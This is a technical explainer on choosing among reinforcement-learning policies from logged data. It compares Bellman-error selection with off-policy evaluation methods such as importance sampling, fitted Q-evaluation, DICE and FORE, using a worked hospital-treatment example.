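# Choosing a policy from logged data: Bellman-error selection and off-policy evaluation compared

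## The selection problem and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its rule for acting, called its policy, to earn more of them. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns only from a fixed record of earlier decisions, such as a hospital's treatment records or the logs of an older controller, because trying out an unproven policy would be expensive or dangerous.

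Training on such a record rarely produces just one policy, because engineers try several algorithms with different hyperparameters. These are settings chosen before training, such as network size or learning rate. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) produced 256 policies per task by combining three algorithms with different network shapes, learning rates and training lengths. In *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tang and Wiens (2021) obtained 96 policies for treating simulated sepsis patients. Engineers can deploy only one policy and may not test any of them first. Offline policy selection is the task of choosing the best policy from such a finite set using only logged data. One family of methods, off-policy evaluation (OPE), estimates how much reward each policy would earn. The other measures how badly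 the value function learned with each policy violates a consistency condition, the Bellman equation.

### Why held-out data gives no ready score

In supervised learning, an engineer choosing among forty image classifiers can hold out some labelled photographs, count each classifier's mistakes on them and keep the classifier with the fewest. The labels work equally well for judging all forty classifiers, but logged rewards don't work equally well for judging every policy. Tang and Wiens point out that a candidate policy may choose a different action from the one logged in the same state, and the log contains only what followed the logged action. Averaging the held-out rewards therefore scores the policy that generated the data, regardless of which candidate is being evaluated.

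Most training algorithms also forecast how well the new policy will do, and these forecasts can be used to rank policies. Paine and colleagues found that the forecasts were too high on every task they tried. In the worst cases, which involved controlling a simulated humanoid, ranking by these forecasts placed the policies of one algorithm, D4PG, at the top when they were the worst.

Much of the research literature avoids the problem by testing policies in the environment. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, give the example of Conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline algorithm. Its developers built it on online algorithms that others had already tuned for the same environments, then chose the step size by running the learned policies. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement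 Learning Work*, say that researchers commonly report the result of the best hyperparameters, as if online evaluations were unlimited. They show for one simulated robot that the preferred algorithm can change with the number of policies one may try out. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, found that researchers in many papers still implicitly choose among policies by online evaluation before "deployment", and seldom state how many evaluations they used. Scores published this way depend on how much tuning was done as well as on the algorithm, so they are a poor guide to the results a hospital would get if it had to choose a policy without testing any first.

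### States, policies and returns

The standard model of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a mean reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that the next state will be $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

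In a toy example, a patient arrives at a hospital ill, and the doctor gives either a mild or a strong drug. The mild drug earns a reward of 0.1 for sparing the patient side effects, and leaves the patient better or worse with equal probability. The strong drug earns no immediate reward but leaves the patient better with probability 0.8. The doctor then either discharges the patient or keeps them another day. Discharge is worth 1 if the patient is better and 0 if worse. Another day is worth 0.8 if the patient is better and 0.5 if worse.

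The horizon $H$ is the number of decisions in an episode, here two. For problems with no natural end, researchers use a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$ and so keeps the total finite. The return is the total reward of an episode, discounted if the setting requires it, and a policy's value $J(\pi)$ is its expected return. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues work with a finite horizon, while Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use discounting. Where a finite-horizon bound contains $H$, its discounted counterpart usually contains $1/(1-\gamma)$.

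Now suppose three candidate policies for the hospital.

- Policy A gives the mild drug and discharges everyone. Its value is $0.1 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.6$.
- Policy B gives the strong drug and discharges everyone, for a value of 0.8.
- Policy C gives the strong drug, discharges patients who are better and keeps those who are worse. Its value is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$, and no policy does better.

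The behaviour policy $\pi_b$ is the policy that collected the data. Suppose the doctors in the data tossed a coin at both decisions. Each decision was logged as a transition $(s, a, r, s')$, which records the state, action, reward and next state, for instance (ill, mild drug, 0.1, worse). With enough episodes, the average logged return will be close to 0.72, which is the value of $\pi_b$ and not of any candidate policy.

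A Q-function gives a predicted return for taking an action in a state. The true Q-function of a policy $\pi$, written $Q^\pi$, gives the expected return from taking that action now and following $\pi$ afterwards. For policy A, $Q^A(\text{ill}, \text{mild}) = 0.6$ and $Q^A(\text{ill}, \text{strong}) = 0.8$, because A discharges everyone at the second step, whichever drug they were given. $Q^*$ is the true Q-function of an optimal policy. It gives higher values for the same two actions, 0.85 and 0.9, because an optimal policy keeps the patients who got worse.

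The greedy policy for a Q-function takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state. The greedy policy for $Q^*$ is optimal, but a Q-function that differs from $Q^*$ can also have an optimal greedy policy. For example, the greedy policy for $Q^A$ is policy C, which is optimal. It gives the strong drug, then discharges or keeps the patient according to their condition.

### The two Bellman operators

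Both families of selectors rest on the fact that true value functions are consistent from one step to the next. What a Q-function predicts now should equal the expected reward plus the discounted value it predicts for the next state. That sum is the Bellman backup, and there are two versions, which differ in how they treat the next action. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the Bellman evaluation operator averages over the actions $\pi$ would take:

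$$(\mathcal{T}^{\pi} q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, q(s',a').$$

The Bellman optimality operator takes the best next action instead:

$$(\mathcal{T} q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} q(s',a').$$

With a finite horizon, $\gamma$ is 1 and both operators return only the reward at the last step. The true value functions are the fixed points of these operators, so $Q^\pi = \mathcal{T}^\pi Q^\pi$ and $Q^* = \mathcal{T} Q^*$.

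A function's Bellman error depends on which operator is used. For the mild drug at the first decision, applying the evaluation operator for policy A to $Q^A$ gives $0.1 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.6$, which matches $Q^A$ because $Q^A$ is the exact value function of policy A. Applying the optimality operator gives $0.1 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.85$, which is 0.25 higher because $Q^A$ is not the value function of optimal treatment.

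OPE methods that learn a value function use $\mathcal{T}^\pi$ separately for each candidate policy. The leading example is fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which learns $Q^\pi$ by repeated regression on logged transitions. *Towards Practical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2024) presents FQE alongside fitted Q-iteration, an algorithm for training policies. The two procedures are nearly identical, except that FQE averages over the target policy's next actions where fitted Q-iteration takes a maximum. Other OPE methods, such as importance sampling, don't need an operator. Importance sampling reweights the logged episodes by how likely the candidate policy was to produce them.

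Selectors that choose among candidates by Bellman error normally use $\mathcal{T}$. They start from Q-functions $q_1, \ldots, q_K$, take the greedy policy of each as the candidate, and look for the function with the smallest

$$\mathcal{E}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\big[(q(s,a) - (\mathcal{T}q)(s,a))^2\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of states and actions in the logged data. In the finite-horizon version one averages this quantity over the $H$ steps.

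A log is not enough to compute the backup exactly, because the probabilities $P$ are unknown and each transition contains just one next state. The gap computed with that single next state is called the temporal-difference (TD) error. It can be large even for a perfect function. At the first decision with the mild drug, $Q^*$ predicts 0.85. The sampled backup is 1.1 if the logged patient got better and 0.6 if the patient got worse, so the TD error has size 0.25 in both cases, although the Bellman error is zero.

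### The pipeline, and three tasks that look alike

Tang and Wiens describe a procedure similar to ordinary model selection. One splits the logged data into a training set and a validation set, trains $K$ candidate policies on the training set, scores each using the validation set, and outputs the policy with the best score. The split matters because a Q-function that has fitted the noise in a dataset will look better on that dataset than it really is. The theory generally assumes this split, but practice varies. Paine and colleagues, for example, use the same data for training and FQE.

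OPE needs only the policies from training, while Bellman-error methods also need the Q-functions, so Zhang and Jiang describe the candidates as pairs $(\pi_i, Q_i)$. In the simplest case, $\pi_i$ is the greedy policy for $Q_i$. But many algorithms for continuous actions train the policy and the Q-function as separate networks, so $\pi_i$ may not be greedy for $Q_i$.

Selection is a different task from OPE, though the two are easy to confuse, partly because OPE is the usual tool for selection. OPE aims to estimate a policy's return $J(\pi)$ accurately, while selection only requires identifying the best candidate. If every estimate is 0.5 too high, the best policy still has the highest estimate. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) notes that researchers first wanted OPE for selection, but that the field then focused almost exclusively on estimating the value of a single policy.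 Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) accordingly score methods separately on estimation and selection in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*.

Several OPE runs with different settings can give different estimates for the same policy, so one must be chosen. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this the secondary task and choosing a policy the primary one. In the hospital, the secondary task would be to decide which of several fitted Q-functions for policy A is closest to $Q^A$. The right choice would show that A is worth 0.6, but not whether to use A or C. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) also addresses the secondary task. Because the policy is fixed, both papers check candidates against $\mathcal{T}^\pi$ rather than $\mathcal{T}$, so their "Bellman error" is a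 different gap from the one above. The secondary task still matters for policy selection because an OPE method used as a selector has its own hyperparameters.

### What counts as a good selection

A selector works from a random sample of data, so no one can expect it to succeed every time. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues call a selection algorithm $\mathcal{L}$ $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-sound if, for the logged data $D$ and the candidate set $\Pi$,

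$$\Pr\big(J(\mathcal{L}(D,\Pi)) \ge J(\pi^\dagger) - \varepsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\pi^\dagger$ is the best policy in $\Pi$. In words, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the chosen policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best candidate. For $\varepsilon = 0.15$ a selector may return policy B or C in the hospital example; for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ only C will do. The comparison is with the best candidate, not with an optimal policy, so a sound selector that starts from a set of bad policies returns a bad policy.

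The same paper defines soundness for both tools. An OPE algorithm is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-sound if its estimate lies within $\varepsilon$ of $J(\pi)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. A Bellman-error selector is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-sound if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the function it returns has a Bellman error within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest in the set. The second definition does not involve the policy's return, and a small Bellman error implies a good policy only under further assumptions. These include data coverage, which means that the log represents well enough the states and actions a policy would visit.

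Experiments need a measure that does not depend on choosing $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and the usual one is top-$k$ regret. Let $\Pi_k$ be the $k$ policies that the selector ranks highest. The normalised version is

$$\text{regret}_k = \frac{\max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi) - \max_{\pi \in \Pi_k} J(\pi)}{\max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi) - \min_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi)}.$$

It is 0 when the best candidate is among the top $k$ and 1 when the top $k$ contains nothing better than the worst candidate. Strict offline selection corresponds to $k=1$. Larger values of $k$ suit a team that can try a few policies before committing to one.

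Many papers also report Spearman's rank correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the policies' ranks by estimated value and their ranks by true value. A value of 1 means identical order and −1 means reversed order. Correlation and regret can rank selectors differently, as two invented selectors for the hospital policies show.

| Policy | True value | Estimate by selector X | Estimate by selector Y |
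|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.85 |

Both selectors have a rank correlation of 0.5, since each swaps one neighbouring pair. Selector X swaps A and B but still picks C, so it has zero regret. Selector Y swaps B and C, so it picks B and has a normalised top-1 regret of one third. Yet Y's estimates are more accurate, with an average error of about 0.07 compared with 0.17 for X.

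If a selector puts the best of three policies first, its rank correlation is at least 0.5. If it puts the best of ten first but the other nine in reverse order, its rank correlation is about −0.45, yet its regret is still zero. Rank correlation penalizes errors in the order of the remaining policies, which don't matter to someone who will deploy only the top one.

These measures can differ in real experiments. The weakest of the four OPE methods that Tang and Wiens compared on the sepsis task had a rank correlation of 0.64. Its first choice was sometimes very poor, with a regret above 0.5 where returns run from −1 to 1, but its top five nearly always included a policy about as good as the best. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues report much weaker rankings for FQE on 90 CQL policies for two Atari games. They use Kendall's coefficient, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the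 wrong order, and obtain 0.12 for Seaquest and 0.02 for Breakout. Leaving ties aside, FQE put about 56 and 51 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. A good first choice from such a ranking would be mostly luck, but only the regret measures how far a bad one falls short of the best policy.

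## Selecting by estimating what each policy would earn

To select a policy by off-policy evaluation, one estimates $J(\pi)$ for every candidate from the log and deploys the candidate with the highest estimate. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the true value, the chosen policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best candidate, because at worst its estimate is $\varepsilon/2$ too high and the best policy's is $\varepsilon/2$ too low. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues show that evaluating many policies takes little more data than evaluating one, because the required number of episodes grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But the estimates have to be good for all the candidates, because taking the maximum favours policies whose estimates are too high. A single large overestimate can lead to a worse policy being chosen even if all the other estimates are accurate.

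### Importance sampling

The earliest OPE methods reweight the logged episodes so that each counts as often as the candidate policy would have produced it. The probability of an episode is a product of the probabilities of its starting state, its actions, its rewards and its next states. Only the action probabilities depend on the policy. When one divides the episode's probability under $\pi$ by its probability under $\pi_b$, everything else cancels, which leaves the importance weight

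$$\rho_{1:H} = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The estimate is the average of weight times return over the $n$ logged episodes:

$$\hat J_{\text{IS}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho^{(i)}_{1:H} \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{t-1} r^{(i)}_t.$$

The importance sampling estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many possible logs. An episode that occurs with probability $p_b$ and has weight $p_\pi/p_b$ contributes $p_\pi$ times its return to the estimate's expected value, and these contributions sum to $J(\pi)$ over all episodes. For this to hold, the behaviour policy must sometimes take every action the candidate might take. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, add that the candidate must not depend on the episodes used to evaluate it, which is another reason to keep a separate validation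 set.

In the hospital example, the doctors tossed a coin for each decision. Policy C is deterministic, so each ratio is 2 when the doctor did what C would have done and 0 otherwise. A quarter of the episodes match C at both steps and get a weight of 4, and the rest get a weight of 0. The matching episodes have an average return of 0.9, so the estimate is 0.9 on average.

The estimate can become very noisy when episodes are long. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions at random for 20 steps and the candidate is deterministic. An episode matches the candidate with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, and a matching episode has weight $2^{20}$. If matching episodes have a return of 1, the candidate's true value is 1, but the variance of the estimate from a single episode is $2^{20}-1$ and roughly doubles with every further step. A standard error of 0.1 would require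 about 105 million episodes. With 100,000 episodes, the estimate is zero about 91 per cent of the time and is about 10.5 if exactly one episode matches.

This is especially bad for selection. If there are fifty such candidates and 100,000 episodes, on average only four or five candidates match any episode. The selector picks one of these, regardless of which policy is best. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that no selector can avoid exponential growth in the worst case without further assumptions, but with importance sampling it occurs even in easy problems.

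Two refinements reduce the variance. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. Suppose that three of eight hospital episodes happen to match C, with returns of 1, 1 and 0.5. The plain estimate is $4 \times 2.5 / 8 = 1.25$, although no patient in this hospital can bring a return above 1.1. The weighted estimate is $2.5/3 \approx 0.83$. It is biased, but the bias vanishes as data accumulate. Per-decision importance sampling multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step,

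$$\hat J_{\text{PDIS}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{t-1} \rho^{(i)}_{1:t}\, r^{(i)}_t,$$

because later actions cannot affect an earlier reward. For policy A, the 0.1 earned by the mild drug then counts with weight 2 in every episode with that drug, instead of weight 4 only where discharge followed. This does not help when the reward comes at the end. Jiang and Li note that the variance of the per-decision form, too, can easily grow exponentially with the horizon.

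Importance sampling also needs the behaviour policy's probabilities, which hospital records don't contain. One can estimate them, but the errors multiply across steps. If the true probability of each logged action is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.55, the weight after 20 steps is 15 per cent of its correct value. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) reports that badly calibrated estimates made OPE highly inaccurate even in a simple navigation task. On medical data, a nearest-neighbour model was better calibrated than the parametric models and gave better value estimates.

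### Occupancy ratios

The product of ratios measures how likely the policy was to follow one exact route, but a reward depends only on the current state and action, however the episode got there. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, therefore applied importance sampling to the distribution of visited states. Later methods use state-action pairs. The discounted occupancy of a policy is

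$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s, a_t=a \mid \pi),$$

and with the occupancy ratio $w(s,a) = d^\pi(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$, where $\mu$ is again the logged distribution, the policy's value is

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[w(s,a)\, r\big].$$

Each reward is now multiplied by one ratio instead of a product of ratios. At the hospital's second decision, 80 per cent of patients under policy C get better and go home, compared with 32.5 per cent in the log, so the ratio is 2.46. For patients who are worse and stay, the figures are 20 and 17.5 per cent, so the ratio is 1.14. Both ratios are smaller than 4, and they apply to half of the patients instead of a quarter, because patients who got better on the mild drug now count too. The estimate is still $0.325 \times 2.46 \times 1 + 0.175 \times 1.14 \times 0.5 = 0.9$.

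*Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) proves that, with finitely many states, the error of such an estimator grows only polynomially with the horizon. But according to *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019), a lower variance is hard to guarantee in general, even when the ratio is known exactly.

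In practice the occupancy ratio is unknown, and it is harder to estimate than an action probability because it depends on where the policy's actions lead. *DualDICE* (Nachum, Chow and colleagues, 2019) learns it without knowing the behaviour policy. It starts from the fact that $\tfrac12 m x^2 - n x$ is smallest at $x = n/m$. If we set $m=\mu(s,a)$ and $n=d^\pi(s,a)$ for every state-action pair, the function that minimises $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_\mu[x^2] - \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[x]$ is the occupancy ratio.

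The second average runs over the candidate's own visits, which the log doesn't contain. Nachum and colleagues get rid of it by writing $x(s,a)$ as $f(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s',a')]$, where $a'$ is an action drawn from the candidate policy. Added up over a discounted episode, these differences cancel except for the first term, and the average becomes $(1-\gamma)\mathbb{E}[f(s_0,a_0)]$, which requires only starting states. The first average now contains the square of an expectation over next states. A single logged next state gives a biased estimate of that square, just as the squared TD error is a biased estimate of the squared Bellman error. A second function removes the square:

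$$\min_f \max_w\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\big(f(s,a)-\gamma f(s',a')\big)w(s,a) - \tfrac12 w(s,a)^2\Big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(s_0,a_0)\big].$$

At the solution, $w$ is the occupancy ratio. The derivation holds only for $\gamma<1$, but *GenDICE* (2020) presents a version that also covers $\gamma=1$. Such methods are often called DICE methods, for "distribution correction estimation". They need neither the product nor the behaviour probabilities, but they require training two functions against each other. Van der Laan and colleagues warn that such minimax problems can be slow and numerically delicate.

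### Fitted Q-evaluation

FQE learns the candidate's value function instead of reweighting rewards. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced it as a simple sequence of ordinary regressions. For a candidate $\pi$ and a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$, such as all settings of a given neural network, the procedure is:

1. Start with any function $q_0$ in $\mathcal{F}$.
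2. For every logged transition, compute the target $y_i = r_i + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s'_i)\, q_{k-1}(s'_i, a')$.
3. Fit $q_k$ to the targets by least squares, $q_k = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac1n \sum_i \big(f(s_i,a_i) - y_i\big)^2$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $K$ rounds.
5. Average the last function over the logged starting states, $\hat J(\pi) = \frac1N \sum_{j=1}^N \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_0^{(j)})\, q_K(s_0^{(j)}, a)$.

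To evaluate policy C, we can start from zero and let $\mathcal{F}$ be a table with a separate entry for each state and action. After one round with plenty of data, the table contains the mean immediate rewards, including 1 for discharging a patient who is better and 0.5 for keeping one who is worse. In the second round, the target for the strong drug averages $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$, which is the correct value. Further rounds change nothing.

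FQE can combine the first step of one patient's treatment with the second step of another's, so unlike importance sampling, it doesn't need any episode to match the candidate policy from start to finish. In a 20-step problem with a moderate number of states, a few thousand episodes may therefore be enough where importance sampling would need millions. Le and colleagues tested FQE on a simulated car-racing task with only images as input, episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and about 94,000 logged transitions. It was much more accurate than per-decision importance sampling and two doubly robust estimators. On an 8×8 grid world, it was about as accurate as the doubly robust estimators.

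### When the regressions go wrong

With a table, each regression can fit the mean of its targets exactly, but with a smaller function class $\mathcal{F}$ it may not. Realizability means that $\mathcal{F}$ contains $Q^\pi$. Bellman completeness is a stronger condition, which requires $\mathcal{F}$ to contain the backup $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ of every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$. FQE needs something like completeness because it has to fit the backup of each intermediate function on the way to $Q^\pi$.

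*Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) gives an example of how FQE can diverge when only realizability holds. The example has six upper states and one lower state. The function class contains the functions $\theta\phi$, where $\phi$ is 0.1 in the upper states and 1 in the lower state, and $\theta$ is the only learned parameter. The true value function has $\theta=1$, so the class is realizable. The lower state makes up 5 per cent of the data but 79 per cent of the policy's discounted visits.

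Now suppose $\theta$ is too high by a small amount $\delta$. The prediction for the lower state is then too high by $\delta$, and with a discount factor of 0.95, the target for an upper state that leads there is too high by $0.95\delta$. Since $\phi$ is only 0.1 in the upper states, $\theta$ would have to be $9.5\delta$ too high to match this target. The few data from the lower state reduce this error, but the least-squares fit still leaves $\theta$ too high by about $2.1\delta$. After ten rounds the error is about 1,700 times as large as at the start. FQE with a table, which is Bellman complete, multiplies errors by at most 0.95 per round.

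Le and colleagues prove an error bound that separates the sources of error. With high probability,

$$|J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)| \le \frac{\gamma^{1/2}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}} \left( \sqrt{C_\mu}\,(2 d_{\mathcal F} + \epsilon) + \frac{2\gamma^{K/2} r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^{1/2}} \right).$$

$\epsilon$ is the statistical error, which shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of transitions, and the last term shrinks as the number of rounds grows. $C_\mu$ measures data coverage. $d_{\mathcal F}$ is the inherent Bellman error, the largest distance from $\mathcal{F}$ to the Bellman backup of any of its members. It is zero under Bellman completeness; otherwise, more data does not reduce it. The factor in front is about 30 for $\gamma=0.9$ and about 1,000 for $\gamma=0.99$, so even a small inherent error can make the bound useless.

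A bigger network does not always solve the problem. Adding functions to a class never hurts realizability, but it can make completeness worse, because the class must then also contain the Bellman backups of the new functions.

Poor coverage causes a different failure, which is perhaps more dangerous for selection. When FQE computes a target, it uses the value of the candidate's action in the next state, even if nobody ever took that action there. The regression then has to extrapolate, and the log contains no data to correct the result. Suppose the doctors never discharged a patient who was worse. Every discharge in the log earned 1, so a regression may well predict 1 for any discharge, even of a patient who is worse.

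| Policy | True value | FQE estimate with this extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| A: mild drug, discharge everyone | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| B: strong drug, discharge everyone | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| C: strong drug, keep those who are worse | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The estimated ranking is the exact reverse of the true one. Only policy C takes only actions that the data covers, so only its estimate is right, and the selector picks the policy that most often sends sick patients home.

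### Learned models and doubly robust estimators

A model-based estimator learns the environment rather than a value function. It fits the transition probabilities $\hat P$ and mean rewards $\hat r$ to the log, then simulates the candidate in the fitted model or computes its value from the Bellman equation. One model can serve all candidates, whereas FQE has to be run again for each. But the model has to predict whole next states, which is much harder than predicting one number if the state is a camera image or a patient's full record. Jiang and Li find that such estimators work very well when the log contains every state-action pair often enough. Otherwise they are biased by an amount that one generally cannot measure from the data.

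Doubly robust estimators use importance sampling to correct a fitted Q-function. For each logged episode, one works backwards from $V_{H+1} = 0$ with

$$V_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\big(r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big),$$

where $\rho_t$ is the ratio for step $t$ alone and $\hat V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\hat Q(s,a)$. The estimate of $J(\pi)$ is the average of $V_1$ over the episodes.

Suppose $\hat Q$ for policy C is exact at the second decision but gives 1.0 instead of 0.9 for the strong drug. The estimate for each episode then starts from 1.0. In the half of the episodes with the strong drug, the term in brackets averages −0.1 and has a weight of 2, so the correction averages −0.1 over all episodes and the estimate comes out at 0.9. If the ratios are right, the estimator is unbiased however bad $\hat Q$ is. A good $\hat Q$ lowers the variance, because the ratios then multiply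 only its errors and the remaining randomness. If the environment in the 20-step example were deterministic and $\hat Q$ were exact, every episode would give the right answer, whether or not its actions matched the candidate's. With $\hat Q = 0$, the formula reduces to per-decision importance sampling.

Jiang and Li also show that even with a perfect $\hat Q$, random rewards and transitions leave variance in the corrected estimate, which the ratios amplify over long episodes. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced weighted doubly robust, a version with normalised weights, and MAGIC, which blends the weighted doubly robust estimate with a purely model-based one.

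When the candidate and behaviour policies are similar, the doubly robust estimator can be much more accurate than a fitted Q-function or importance sampling alone. On a small grid world with an evaluation set of size 250, *Intrinsically Efficient, Stable, and Bounded Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a root-mean-square error of 2.9 for the fitted Q-function, 0.64 for per-decision importance sampling and 0.17 for the doubly robust estimator. Both policies were the same trained policy with a little random noise, so the importance ratios stayed close to 1 most of the time. A new treatment policy may differ far more from the doctors' usual decisions.

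*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 estimators in eight environments and found that none was best overall. MAGIC with FQE came within 10 per cent of the best estimator in 30.0 per cent of conditions, compared with 23.7 per cent for FQE alone, 19.0 per cent for the 2018 method based on state-distribution ratios and 4.7 per cent for the best pure importance-sampling method. Hybrids did best when the function class was badly wrong for the problem, while FQE did best with little data. These figures measure the accuracy of single estimates, not how well the estimators work for choosing among policies.

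### Removing Bellman completeness

FQE diverged in the seven-state example because the regression gave most weight to states the policy rarely visits. In December 2025, van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, proposed changing only these weights. The targets stay the same, but each squared error in step 3 counts in proportion to an occupancy ratio:

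$$q_k = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac1n \sum_i \hat w(s_i,a_i)\big(f(s_i,a_i) - y_i\big)^2.$$

The ratio compares the logged distribution with an occupancy $d_\beta$. This describes the visits of the candidate policy when it starts from the logged states, with its own discount factor $\beta$. By construction,

$$d_\beta = (1-\beta)\,\xi + \beta\, d_\beta P_\pi,$$

where $\xi$ is the starting distribution and $d_\beta P_\pi$ is the distribution one step after $d_\beta$. Since $d_\beta$ contains $\beta$ times its own next-step distribution, the mean square of any function one step later is at most $1/\beta$ times its mean square now. The Bellman backup also multiplies by $\gamma$, so it changes the root-mean-square distance between two functions by a factor of at most $\gamma/\sqrt{\beta}$. This is below 1 whenever $\beta > \gamma^2$. A least-squares fit in the same weighting cannot increase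 the distance again, provided the class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Each round therefore brings the fit closer to a fixed point, and if the class contains $Q^\pi$, that fixed point is $Q^\pi$. Bellman completeness is no longer necessary.

Weighted FQE requires estimating the ratio first, and the log must cover everything the candidate does. Errors in the ratio matter only when the class also fails to fit the backups, so rough weights may be good enough if the class is nearly complete. Ordinary neural networks of fixed size don't form a convex class, so the theory doesn't apply to them directly. In a simulated cart-and-pole task, van der Laan and Kallus compared weighted and unweighted FQE on 50 datasets of 25,000 transitions. Unweighted FQE did not break down in this task, and weighting gave a modest but consistent gain, reducing the mean error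 by 14 per cent, from 6.000 to 5.148, and helping in 44 of the 50 datasets.

Estimating the ratio with a DICE method would bring back a similar problem, because the guarantees for such methods require the second function's class to be rich enough to detect errors in the ratio. Fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation (FORE), which van der Laan and Kallus published in July 2026, needs no second function. It follows the same pattern as FQE but moves forwards in time. Write $x_i$ for a logged state-action pair, $x_i^+$ for the next state with an action drawn from the candidate, and $x_j^0$ for one of $m$ starting pairs. FORE sets $w_0=1$, and in each round it fits a function $h$ by minimising

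$$\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{h(x_i)}\Big) - (1-\gamma)\frac1m\sum_j h(x^0_j) - \gamma\,\frac{\sum_i w_k(x_i)\,h(x_i^+)}{\sum_i w_k(x_i)}.$$

The new ratio $w_{k+1}$ is $e^h$, rescaled so that its average over the log is 1. The first term limits the total, while the second and third terms raise the ratio where the policy starts and where it goes next.

FORE converges because its update and its fit both use the same measure of distance between probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Passing two distributions through the same random transitions cannot increase their divergence. Mixing each with the same starting distribution, with weight $1-\gamma$ on the starting distribution, then multiplies the divergence by at most $\gamma$. The fit also minimises KL divergence, so it does not undo this reduction. The true ratio must be in the fitted class, or close to it, but the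 intermediate ratios need not be. With FORE weights, the error in the seven-state example shrinks to 0.80 times its previous size each round instead of growing by a factor of 2.1.

Van der Laan and Kallus also tested FORE on a continuous problem in which $Q^\pi$ and the ratio were both realizable but neither class was complete. With 10,000 transitions, plain linear FQE diverged to an error of about 42,000, while FQE with FORE weights had an error of 0.052. A minimax method that learns the Q-function against a second function had a lower error, 0.025. Reweighting the rewards directly with the FORE ratio gave an error of 0.428, so the ratio was much more useful for weighting FQE than for estimating the policy's value directly.

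FORE replaces an assumption about value functions with one about ratios, which is not always easier to satisfy. Its theory requires the true ratio to be positive throughout the logged data, but a greedy policy never takes most of the logged actions, so its ratio for them is zero. One can restrict the data to the pairs the policy would visit, if those are known, but van der Laan and Kallus acknowledge that ratios for nearly deterministic policies may be harder to estimate than value functions. Candidates in offline selection are often nearly deterministic. The experiments with both methods measured the error for one policy at a time, so they don't show whether better estimates would have led to better choices among many policies.

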